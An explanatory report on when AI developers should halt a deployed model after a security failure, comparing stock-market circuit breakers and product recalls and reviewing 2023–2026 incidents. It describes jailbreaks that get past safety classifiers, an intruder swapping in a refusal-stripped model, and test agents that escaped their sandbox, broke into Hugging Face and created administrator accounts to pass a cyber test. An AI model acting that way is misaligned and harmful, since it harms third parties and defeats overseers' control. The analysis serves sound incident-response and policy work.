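# When a developer should halt a deployed AI model everywhere after a security failure

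## Circuit breakers, recalls and ways to restrict a model

In a worldwide halt, a developer switches off all users' access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model, temporarily or permanently. This is the most drastic step a developer can take after finding a serious security failure in a model already in use. Narrower measures include repairing the fault while the model keeps running, blocking one kind of request, suspending some accounts and going back to an older version.

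Halting a hosted model is a hard decision because it stops ordinary use along with misuse. AI developers have faced this decision only a few times. Stock exchanges and manufacturers have far more experience of stopping something that many people rely on. Exchanges use circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices collapse, and makers of cars, medicines and other goods issue recalls.

### How a model reaches its users

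A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers or those of a few cloud companies, and users never receive them. When a person types a request into an app, the app sends it to a server, which runs the model and returns an answer. Programmers reach the same model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send it requests, and many of them build products on it.

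Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, uses all of these routes. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the company's own apps, its platform for programmers, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers can also use Claude through Copilot, a programming assistant from the software-hosting company GitHub that offers models from several developers. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, GitHub (2026) listed ten places where Copilot customers could select it, from code editors to a phone app. Three days later Anthropic suspended the model, and GitHub removed it from all ten the same day while the other Claude models kept running.

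The developer of a hosted model can halt it by stopping the servers from answering, whereas a carmaker that discovers faulty brakes can't disable the cars it has already sold. An accident at GitHub suggests how little a halt takes. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026) reports that on 17 June 2026 a single faulty configuration change made most of Copilot's frontier chat models unavailable in all regions. Engineers were investigating within 15 minutes, and the models came back automatically once they had reversed the change, a little over an hour after the outage began. Where another company hosts the model, the developer also needs that company's cooperation. During the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a notice copied by Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026).

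A developer's ability to switch off a model depends on keeping control of its weights. Some developers publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. Websites that host the files can hinder casual misusers by taking them down, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats publication as irreversible because the developer cannot withdraw copies that people already have or make those people install a repaired version. A developer can also lose control under a contract. In a court filing reported by Axios (2026), Anthropic stated that it had no "kill switch" for models that the US Department of Defense had deployed in classified settings. A developer may therefore halt public access worldwide while some copies keep running.

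### Security failures, jailbreaks and safety classifiers

A security failure occurs when someone breaches a model's protections or the systems that run it, or shows that a breach is possible. The term covers quite different events. A glossary of attacks on AI from the US government's standards institute, NIST (2025), separates "misuse enablement" from "privacy compromise". Misuse enablement means getting round the technical restrictions that an owner has placed on a system, for example to get help with a cyberattack. Privacy compromise means gaining unauthorised access to restricted information, such as training data or model weights.

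A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and it belongs under misuse enablement. NIST classes it as a direct prompting attack, which a user carries out by sending requests. The attacker needs only an ordinary account, not a stolen password or access to the developer's computers.

Jailbreaks differ greatly in what they unlock. Anthropic describes minor jailbreaks as those that obtain answers which are very unlikely to be harmful and which the safeguards block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of them, so an attacker does not need a new jailbreak at each stage of an attack. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant, and expects people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones in its models. The discovery of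 a jailbreak in a deployed model is therefore routine and does not by itself show how serious the danger is.

Much of the protection against jailbreaks comes from safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. In Fable 5, requests flagged as concerning cybersecurity, biology or chemistry go to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told of the switch. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions. Such a classifier is a narrower measure than halting the model everywhere, because it runs continuously and restricts only individual requests.

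Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones. Developers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set a wide "safety margin", accepting more blocked requests from honest users in return for fewer misses. Classifiers have become more elaborate as attackers have learned to disguise their requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that evaluates each answer in the context of the conversation, since an answer in coded language can look innocent by itself. To save computation, it reserves its more compute-intensive checks for exchanges that a lighter check has flagged. Developers can retrain a classifier after a new jailbreak is discovered, often without changing the main model, so the repair need not interrupt the service.

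### From limits on users to full removal

The fullest catalogue of responses is in *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It groups the restrictions a developer can place on a model after release into five types. It covers only models whose developers still control access, because most of these restrictions are unenforceable on open-weight models.

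| Type of restriction | Examples | Who loses access or functions |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block particular people or groups; keep access only for an approved list | The blocked users, or everyone off the list |
| Frequency | Cap the requests per hour, the number of users, or the number of apps built on the model | Heavy users first |
| Capabilities and features | Filter answers; shorten the text the model can take into account; stop customers from retraining it; limit its freedom to act without supervision | Everyone who relied on the feature |
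| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications; offer only versions built for one purpose; cut the model off from the web and other tools | Customers in the affected fields |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model from the market; cut power to its servers; destroy it; bar its return until an independent review approves | Everyone |

A developer can combine these restrictions. It might let only approved outside auditors retrain the model, or limit the model's autonomy only in high-stakes applications. The approved list is especially useful in an emergency, because the developer can cut off the general public while still serving customers such as emergency services and energy companies. For most users, this has nearly the same effect as a worldwide halt, though it is a narrower measure.

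The paper gives two invented examples of how a developer might make this choice. In the milder one, a company raises its cap on the number of requests users may send per hour, which makes it practical to run the model as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own. Journalists then discover a political destabilisation campaign run with such agents, and other agents are found stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old cap for everyone except pre-approved safety-critical customers, and lifts it some months later, after identifying the culprits and adding further controls. Restoring the cap was a reasonable first response because raising it had made the misuse practical.

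In the graver case, the company removes its model from service entirely because each narrower measure has failed or predictably would. Somebody leaks the weights of a rival's powerful model, and attackers use it to write prompts that get past the company's filters. The filters catch some attacks, but the company cannot close the gaps fast enough, and its model gives out dangerous information, including a process for making airborne rabies. The managers consider keeping the service open to approved customers but reject the idea because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue the attacks. They restore service only after they have trained their defences against the leaked model and tested the result. This scenario is a planning exercise, so it is not evidence of how often such a situation arises.

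Within the "shutdown" type, withdrawal from the market corresponds to a worldwide halt. O'Brien and colleagues add that the developer may also have to withdraw earlier versions if it is unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem. Cutting the power and destroying the model go further, and make restoring the model slower or impossible.

Companies have withdrawn AI systems outright before. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter 16 hours after release in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days in 2022. NIST treats Tay as a security failure because users had poisoned it with the messages it was learning from, while Galactica tended to make things up. Neither system had been available long enough for other products to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be more hesitant to withdraw models that customers have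 built deeply into their own services.

The paper also leaves open whether people or an automatic system should start a restriction. It gives reasons for automatic restrictions where a failure unfolds quickly, or where a company has promised to act at a certain threshold and needs to do so reliably. It also favors letting people impose restrictions, since monitoring can miss a problem that no threshold anticipated, and some situations call for deliberation. Both arrangements have a trigger, the observation or finding that sets off a halt.

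### A rollback: GPT-4o in April 2025

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, has no separate entry in the catalogue, though it is among the most practical of the narrower measures. The best-documented example concerns GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update on Friday 25 April 2025. Over the weekend, staff saw from early use that the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the response. Late on Sunday the company changed the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, a stopgap that quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

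The problem came from training, not from an attack or a breach of the model's protections, so it was not a security failure. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model had done well in the company's tests before release and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that it was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

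The episode is still useful for judging rollback as a remedy. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they kept a working service throughout. But rollback depended on having an earlier version without the fault, so it would not fix a jailbreak that works equally well on the older model. Some users were also presumably still talking to the faulty version for about a day, which is tolerable when the fault is flattery but might not be when it is help with a weapon.

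### The market-wide circuit breaker

In finance, a circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when prices move by a set amount. (An AI training technique has the same name but is unrelated.) US exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost more than 20 per cent in a day. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the finance professor Hui Chen explains that regulators wanted to give people time to gather information and decide calmly.

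The present rule compares the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, with its level at the previous day's close. Before 3:25 p.m. (35 minutes before the normal close), a fall of 7 per cent stops trading for 15 minutes, and if the fall then reaches 13 per cent, trading stops for another 15 minutes. A fall of 20 per cent at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. According to the law firm Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), each of the two lower levels can stop trading only once a day, and the halt also covers share dealing outside the exchanges. Options and futures markets stop at the same time, so traders cannot simply move their orders elsewhere in the US system.

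The exchanges calculate the exact index levels in advance each day, and trading halts when the index reaches one. This is an automatic rule, meaning that the halt follows from a stated condition without anyone's judgement. Choosing the condition took judgement, and regulators have revised it several times. According to the SEC, the US market regulator, the previous rule, replaced in 2013, used falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in the Dow. Market-wide halts are rare. Vereckey counts one between 1988 and the start of 2020, in October 1997, and four within ten days in March 2020, all four at the lowest current threshold. People disagree about whether halts calm markets or unsettle them.

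Exchanges also pause trading in individual shares. If a share's price moves to the edge of a permitted band around its average over the preceding five minutes and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes while the rest of the market continues.

### How a recall works

In a recall, a manufacturer removes or corrects a product already sold, on its own initiative or on a regulator's order. Recalls usually begin with scattered evidence, such as complaints, warranty claims, accident reports or the manufacturer's own test results. Someone then has to judge whether the evidence amounts to a defect, and whether the defect is dangerous enough to act on. For cars sold in the United States, the manufacturer normally makes that judgement first, and manufacturers have sometimes put it off for years. Once a manufacturer concludes that a safety defect exists, it has five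 working days to notify the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency can also open its own investigation and order a recall if the manufacturer refuses to act.

The manufacturer next writes to the registered owners and offers a free remedy, usually a repair but sometimes a replacement or refund. Dealers may not hand over new cars covered by the recall until they have been repaired. Cars already on the road are harder to reach because owners can ignore the letter and keep driving. Some manufacturers now fix software faults wirelessly, which makes their recalls more like repairing a hosted model, but a worn or badly made part still requires a visit to a workshop. Contaminated medicine can't be repaired, so the company takes back the affected batches from warehouses and pharmacies.

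Recalls follow a discretionary rule, under which a named person or body judges whether to halt. The law sets some duties and deadlines, but most take effect only after somebody has concluded that a dangerous defect exists. Reinstatement (returning a halted product to use) also depends on remedying the particular defect, whereas trading resumes automatically after a 15-minute market halt.

### What carries over to AI

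The records of circuit breakers and recalls are relevant to AI because both involve stopping something that many people depend on before anyone knows how serious the danger is. Those in charge can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a halt for a hazard that turns out to be absent or far smaller than feared, and a missed alarm is a real hazard for which the halt came too late or never came. Circuit breakers work mostly by fixed rule and recalls mostly by judgement, which are the two ways a developer or government could organise the suspension of a model.

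Neither circuit breakers nor recalls closely match the halt of an AI model. An exchange measures prices continuously and everyone accepts the number, but AI developers, as Anthropic acknowledges, have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, so a threshold like "7 per cent" has no obvious counterpart. Recalled goods are mostly physical and come back slowly, if at all, whereas a developer can withdraw a hosted model from everyone at once. A halt is therefore more effective than a recall against misuse through the service, but also more abrupt for honest users, who cannot keep using the model until it is fixed.

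Developers should be cautious about applying lessons from recalls and market circuit breakers to AI models, mainly because models face adversaries. A brake defect does not adapt to the repair. Traders do anticipate market halts, but generally to protect their own money and seldom to defeat the rule. People who want a model's help with cyberattacks have a direct interest in getting past the developer's safeguards, and Anthropic expects them to keep trying. A repaired model may therefore face a new attack on the day it returns, and attackers who learn exactly what triggers a halt could cause one on purpose.

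## Which security failures a worldwide halt can stop

A worldwide halt helps only to the extent that continued service adds to the harm. A developer can judge this by estimating how much damage another day of service would add. The estimate excludes damage already done, which a halt cannot undo, and damage that would continue with the developer's servers switched off. A halt would therefore do little about some very grave failures, such as the theft of a model's weights, but it could do much to limit a leak of chat titles and billing details.

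### Jailbreaks

Someone using a jailbreak on a hosted model needs the developer's servers for every answer. A halt therefore ends the misuse immediately, even by attackers the developer has not identified, though attackers keep any answers they have already saved.

A developer usually doesn't need to halt a model because of a narrow jailbreak, and halting for every one would make it hard to run a dependable service. The developer can instead refuse all requests on the subject the jailbreak unlocks until it has retrained a safety classifier to recognise the technique. The block will deny some chemists or doctors answers they have good reason to want, but most users won't notice it. A halt would add protection only if attackers could rephrase their requests faster than the developer could adjust the block.

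A universal jailbreak in public circulation is much harder to contain. Blocking one subject leaves the others open, and suspending known attackers' accounts does little when anyone who reads the instructions can open a new one. How far the jailbreak has spread matters as much as how many subjects it covers. If a researcher has reported it privately and nobody else has found it, another day of service adds little harm, and the developer can fix the flaw with the model running, though it can't be certain that nobody else has found it. Once the instructions are public, the number of people able to misuse the model may grow by the hour.

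Even then, the developer can instead restrict the model to approved customers, or send all requests in dangerous fields to an older model, as Fable 5 already does with requests its classifiers flag. The second option works only if the classifiers still recognise those requests. If the jailbreak disguises requests from the classifiers, the developer can no longer separate dangerous use from ordinary use, and the case for halting the model everywhere is strongest.

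### Leaks of users' data

In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the leak to a bug in an open-source library that the servers used to fetch stored user information. If a user's request was cancelled at the wrong moment, the answer could remain in a shared connection, and the next person to use that connection sometimes received it. On 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests, which made the leak worse.

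The halt stopped the bug from sending more people's data to strangers, but it could not help those whose data strangers had already seen. Besides the chat titles, the bug may have exposed the names, email addresses, payment addresses and partial card details of 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believes that extremely few of them had their data shown to someone else.

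OpenAI's *ChatGPT Web Interface Incident* (2023), a log from its status page, records the first notice at 9:41 a.m. Pacific time. Engineers had identified the cause a little over two hours later. They restored the service without conversation histories by 2:14 p.m., and all users had access again by 7:54 p.m. By this log, the outage lasted about ten hours. Digital Trends (2023) counts from 8 a.m. and reports nearly 12.

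OpenAI later reopened the service with conversation histories hidden, but hiding them as a first response would not have stopped billing details from leaking through the account page and through confirmation emails sent to the wrong subscribers. OpenAI discovered these other routes only on deeper investigation. When a developer knows that data is leaking but not by how many routes, closing the whole service is safer than closing the one route it has noticed. The fault lay in the software around the model, so a developer facing a similar leak could keep the model available through any product that does not use the faulty component.

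### Stolen credentials and compromised apps

The next case concerns a connected product, not a general-purpose model. Salesloft, a sales software company, owns Drift, a chat agent that companies place on their websites. An intruder stole Drift's OAuth tokens, which let one program act inside another on a customer's behalf. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder used them between 8 and 18 August 2025 to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, whose software stores companies' sales records. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens for those connections on 20 August.

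Salesloft announced only on 2 September that it would take Drift offline, according to Salesforce Ben's *Salesloft Takes Drift Offline to Build Security Following Hack Targeting Salesforce Customers*. The shutdown began at 6 a.m. Eastern time on 5 September and lasted until 16 September.

By then the reported thefts from Salesforce had been over for 18 days, so the shutdown cannot have stopped them. Revoking the tokens was the measure that mattered, because a thief holding a valid token may be able to use it whether or not the chat agent is running. For the same reason, customers who had connected Drift to other services with keys they managed themselves were still at risk after the shutdown. Salesloft could not cancel those keys and had to ask the customers to do it.

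The shutdown was still defensible, since revoking tokens had not clearly removed the intruder. In early September the intruder created at least one new user account, which Cloud Security Alliance interprets as a way to get back in after losing the tokens. The theft was also wider than Salesloft had first thought. Google's threat analysts found that the intruder had obtained tokens for Drift's email product, and Salesloft told customers to treat all their Drift connections as potentially compromised. Mandiant, the security firm that Salesloft hired, dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, the day Drift went offline. This timing suggests that the shutdown helped end the intruder's access, although Salesloft was also replacing credentials and isolating systems around then.

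An AI developer may face the same problem with stolen API keys, hijacked accounts or an app that connects its model to people's email. Cancelling the keys, suspending the accounts or disconnecting the app will normally work as well as a halt, and faster than Salesloft's shutdown did. A halt adds protection when the intruder may still be inside the systems that issue the keys, because the intruder could steal the new keys too.

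### Hidden tampering

An intruder can also change the model itself while the service still appears normal. This happened in November 2026 to Prime Intellect, a company that hosts other developers' models. According to its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026), an intruder replaced one deployment of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with an "abliterated" copy, meaning one modified to seldom or never refuse a request. The copy answered customers for a little over 53 hours.

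In the company's tests, the substitute scored the same as the original on two tests of ability, so customers would have had trouble noticing the change. But it refused only 1 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 98 for the original, and none of a set of 240, compared with 198.

Continued service adds to this kind of harm because every answer comes from the altered model. But a halt can't begin until somebody detects the change, and at that point restoring a verified copy is quicker and leaves customers with a working model. Only one host's deployment had changed in the incident, so there was no reason to stop the model elsewhere. A worldwide halt makes more sense when the developer doesn't know which copies are sound, or when the tampering happened during training and earlier versions may contain it too.

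The intrusion mainly harmed customers who depended on the model's refusals, such as a company that had built a public chatbot on it. People who wanted a version without refusals gained little, because the intruder had used weights that anyone could download.

### Agents acting outside their limits

Agents can cause a security failure without an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models for skill in cyberattacks when agents running on them escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. The agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to pass the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes unsanctioned activity by about 1,200 agents between 7 and 13 July.

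Two models took part in the intrusion. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of it to a research model that a few staff used and the company never intended to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. Notebookcheck (2026) dates its general release to 9 July, two days before the agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers. The copies under test differed from the public version because OpenAI had removed the classifiers and reduced other safeguards to measure the model's full abilities. On 19 July, in a separate test, a third model related to the company's forthcoming Astra acted against OpenAI's own systems. Neither that model nor Astra took part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

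OpenAI stopped the internal work but did not withdraw the public version of Sol, and the incident did not affect the availability of its products. The company began ending the test runs on 19 July, after a security alert, and blocked the test the next day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and added a week later that it had deactivated the research model, encrypted it and closed it to researchers. By 25 July the company had stopped all training and use of that model and of models derived from it, though it found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July.

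Keeping Sol available was probably right, because the harm came from a test environment that the public did not use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports this with an experiment run after the incident. Giving a model the same instructions and surrounding software as in ChatGPT could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. That result came too late to guide OpenAI's decision in the first days. The experiment also measured what a model does when trying to pass a test, not what a determined attacker could get it to do. Sol had been on general release for less than two weeks, so a short halt to check the public safeguards would not have been absurd.

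If agents in the public service had been responsible, a halt would have stopped them from taking new steps, since an agent needs the model to choose each one. It would not have undone the changes they had already made. OpenAI's staff had to delete 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and rebuild a compromised group of servers. If the developer can tell which agents have gone wrong, cutting them off from the internet or stopping only the tasks involved might work as well as a halt.

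OpenAI announced several other stoppages in 2026, but all of them concerned internal work or a model it had not yet released, not the withdrawal of a public model.

| When | What OpenAI stopped or withheld | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Staff access to a model for long-running tasks, later restored | Unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed |
| From 19 July | The cybersecurity test, then all work with the research model | The Hugging Face incident |
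| 7 August | Internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls | Signs that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities |
| September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns |
| October | Live internet access for its most advanced systems, which now practise on a simulated internet | A model had briefly reached the live web |

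OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first case. The company caught the problem while few people were using the model, so it could pause access, write new tests, strengthen the safeguards and then let staff back in under monitoring. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) covers the second case, the Astra pause. The company paused Astra because of the model's own test results, not because of the Hugging Face intrusion. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* makes the same distinction.

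The August pause disrupted the company's research the most. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports substantial delays to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, while engineers strengthened the research systems. Customers could carry on as before, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on products for them continued. The two later decisions did not withdraw a public model either. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) concerns an unreleased model, and Mehrotra's *OpenAI is locking its most advanced AI models offline* (2026) describes a limit on how OpenAI's systems practise.

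Stopping internal work can prevent harm to outsiders, and it might have protected Hugging Face if OpenAI had acted earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool had picked up suspicious activity from the same test, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. Pauses in internal work are weak evidence, though, of how a developer would behave when millions of people depend on the model.

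### Stolen and published weights

A thief who has copied a model's weights can still run the model and remove its safeguards after the developer halts its service, while everyone else loses access. The developer's urgent tasks are to find out how the weights got out, close that route and protect the remaining copies. OpenAI took similar precautions after the July incident, moving the research model's weights to restricted storage and removing copies from their original locations.

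A halt may still help in unusual circumstances. The servers that answer users' requests hold the weights, so if an intruder is still copying the weights from those servers, the developer may have to shut them down to stop the theft. Attackers may also study stolen weights to find prompts that defeat the safeguards on a hosted model, as in the hypothetical emergency that O'Brien and colleagues describe. In that case, a halt protects the hosted model from the attacks but has no effect on the stolen copy.

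Withdrawing published weights achieves little more, as Microsoft found with WizardLM-2. Microsoft's researchers announced the open-weight model on 15 April 2024, then removed it within hours because they had forgotten a required test for toxic language. Android Authority reproduces the apology they posted on 16 April. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had by then downloaded the model and reposted it on the sites Microsoft had deleted it from.

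The copies remained available for years. Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, the page for one re-uploaded copy, showed 9,808 downloads in one month in the summer of 2026. Some companies also ran the model for customers. According to OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B*, a listing on a service that passes requests to many hosts, the model's last provider stopped on 18 November 2026, 31 months after Microsoft withdrew the model.

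Releasing the model without a toxicity test may have done no harm. OctoAI, a hosting company that kept offering the model, arranged such a test with a specialist firm. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* gives the model a score of 98.33, against 89.46 for the model on which Microsoft had based it, where a higher score means less toxic output. OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, and the test did not measure whether the model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. If the hazard had been serious, Microsoft would still have had no better way to recover the copies.

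### Whether attackers switch to other models

Even if a halt cuts off every attacker, some may turn to another model, so the halt may prevent less harm than the model was enabling. Suppose seven of every ten people misusing a jailbroken model could get equally good help from a rival company's model or one they had downloaded. Switching off the first model would prevent only the misuse by the other three. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July.

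This substitution argument applies to misuse but not to every security failure. Strangers could see ChatGPT users' billing details only through ChatGPT, so shutting it down stopped the leak. The same is true of a tampered deployment, and mostly true of agents that go wrong without anyone directing them, since no one is trying to continue the harm with a rival's model.

The argument also does not justify leaving a jailbreak unrepaired. Someone blocked by a better classifier can go elsewhere too, so substitution reduces the benefit of every restriction on misuse. It especially weakens the case for a halt because a halt harms honest users the most.

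Developers could also all rely on this argument, each citing the others as a reason not to stop. Anthropic has made a similar argument about development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, and describes the company's argument against one developer pausing alone. That argument concerns competition over future models. It is weaker when a developer has found a specific fault in a model already in use, because the developer can identify the misuse that a halt would interrupt.

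The best reply to the substitution argument is that a uniquely capable model has no ready substitute. If only one available model can help with a certain kind of attack, halting it leaves attackers with worse tools or none. Astra shows what such a model might look like. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rates it as able, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating.

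An ability that is new to OpenAI's models may already exist in another developer's. By August 2026, according to ITPro, Anthropic had described an incident similar to the one at Hugging Face, and Meta had also reported a model with dangerous cyber abilities. But a rival's model is a substitute only if attackers can use it, which rules out models that the rival keeps inside the company or protects with safeguards that nobody has broken. The models that attackers can reach have to be compared on the task that the jailbreak unlocks, because a model's general ranking is weak evidence of how well it does that task. The suspension of Fable 5 also raised the question of whether attackers had a substitute.

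Any such advantage is also temporary. If comparable models will be available in a few months, a halt can only delay an attack. The delay is valuable when defenders can use it to repair the systems at risk, but the halt may also deprive them of a useful tool. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the July intrusion, safety restrictions on AI models blocked some of its work, and its staff used open-source models instead (SecureWorld, *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, 2026). A halt would likewise leave every defender who relied on the model needing a substitute, which would be worse the more exceptional the halted model was.

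Whatever the security failure, the benefit of a halt depends on how much of the remaining harm would come through the developer's own servers.

| Failure | What a worldwide halt stops | What it leaves | Narrower measure that may do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | Further misuse for one task or a few | Saved answers; help from other models | Block the subject and retrain the classifier |
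| Universal jailbreak in public circulation | Misuse of many kinds, by all attackers at once | Saved answers; attackers who switch models | Approved customers only, or an older model for dangerous subjects |
| Leak of users' data | Further exposure through the service | Data that others have already seen | Close the faulty feature, once engineers know every route |
| Stolen credentials or compromised app | Misuse that passes through the service | Stolen data; keys that still open other companies' systems | Revoke keys, suspend accounts, disconnect the app |
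| Hidden tampering | Answers from the altered model | Earlier answers; copies elsewhere | Restore a verified copy |
| Agents outside their limits | New steps by agents running on the model | Damage done; accounts and programs left behind | Stop the affected tasks; cut internet access |
| Stolen weights | Usually nothing, unless the theft is still under way on the servers | The thief's copy | Close the route of theft and isolate the remaining copies |
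| Published weights | Use of the developer's own hosted copy | Every downloaded copy | Ask websites to remove the files, which only hinders casual misuse |

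## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide, three days after releasing them. The US government forced the halt, citing national security, and Anthropic opposed it. According to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026), this was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline. The case is the closest so far to a worldwide halt of a frontier model over a jailbreak, but because the government forced it, it is poor evidence of what a developer would choose on its own.

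### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released on 9 June, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep that ability from the public. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times in advance and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

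Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models and is one of its largest investors. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the company was responding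 to the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

On Friday, Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and urged him to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Amodei replied that the jailbreak was narrow and less dangerous than a universal one.

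Accounts differ on what the officials demanded. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic could either fix the jailbreak or remove the models. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Only the first account left room for a measure narrower than removal. Fortune (2026) reports that officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to work with them and had used export controls as a last resort.

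The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

### How an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order did not tell Anthropic to switch anything off. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and to access to them.

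Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's own country (a "deemed export"). The order therefore applied to a French engineer on a temporary visa in California as much as to a customer in France, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans who could still lawfully use them.

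Officials may well have expected this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by revoking all access. Their other actions and statements also suggest that they wanted Americans to lose access. They had spent the day trying to get the model withdrawn, and an official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that it had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

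Export law was poorly suited to this order. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted foreign nationals of every country. It is also doubtful that answering a user's request "releases" a model's technology, because the user never sees the weights or the source code. The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak, because the same rules do not treat a compiled program as a deemed export, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

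### The government's reasons

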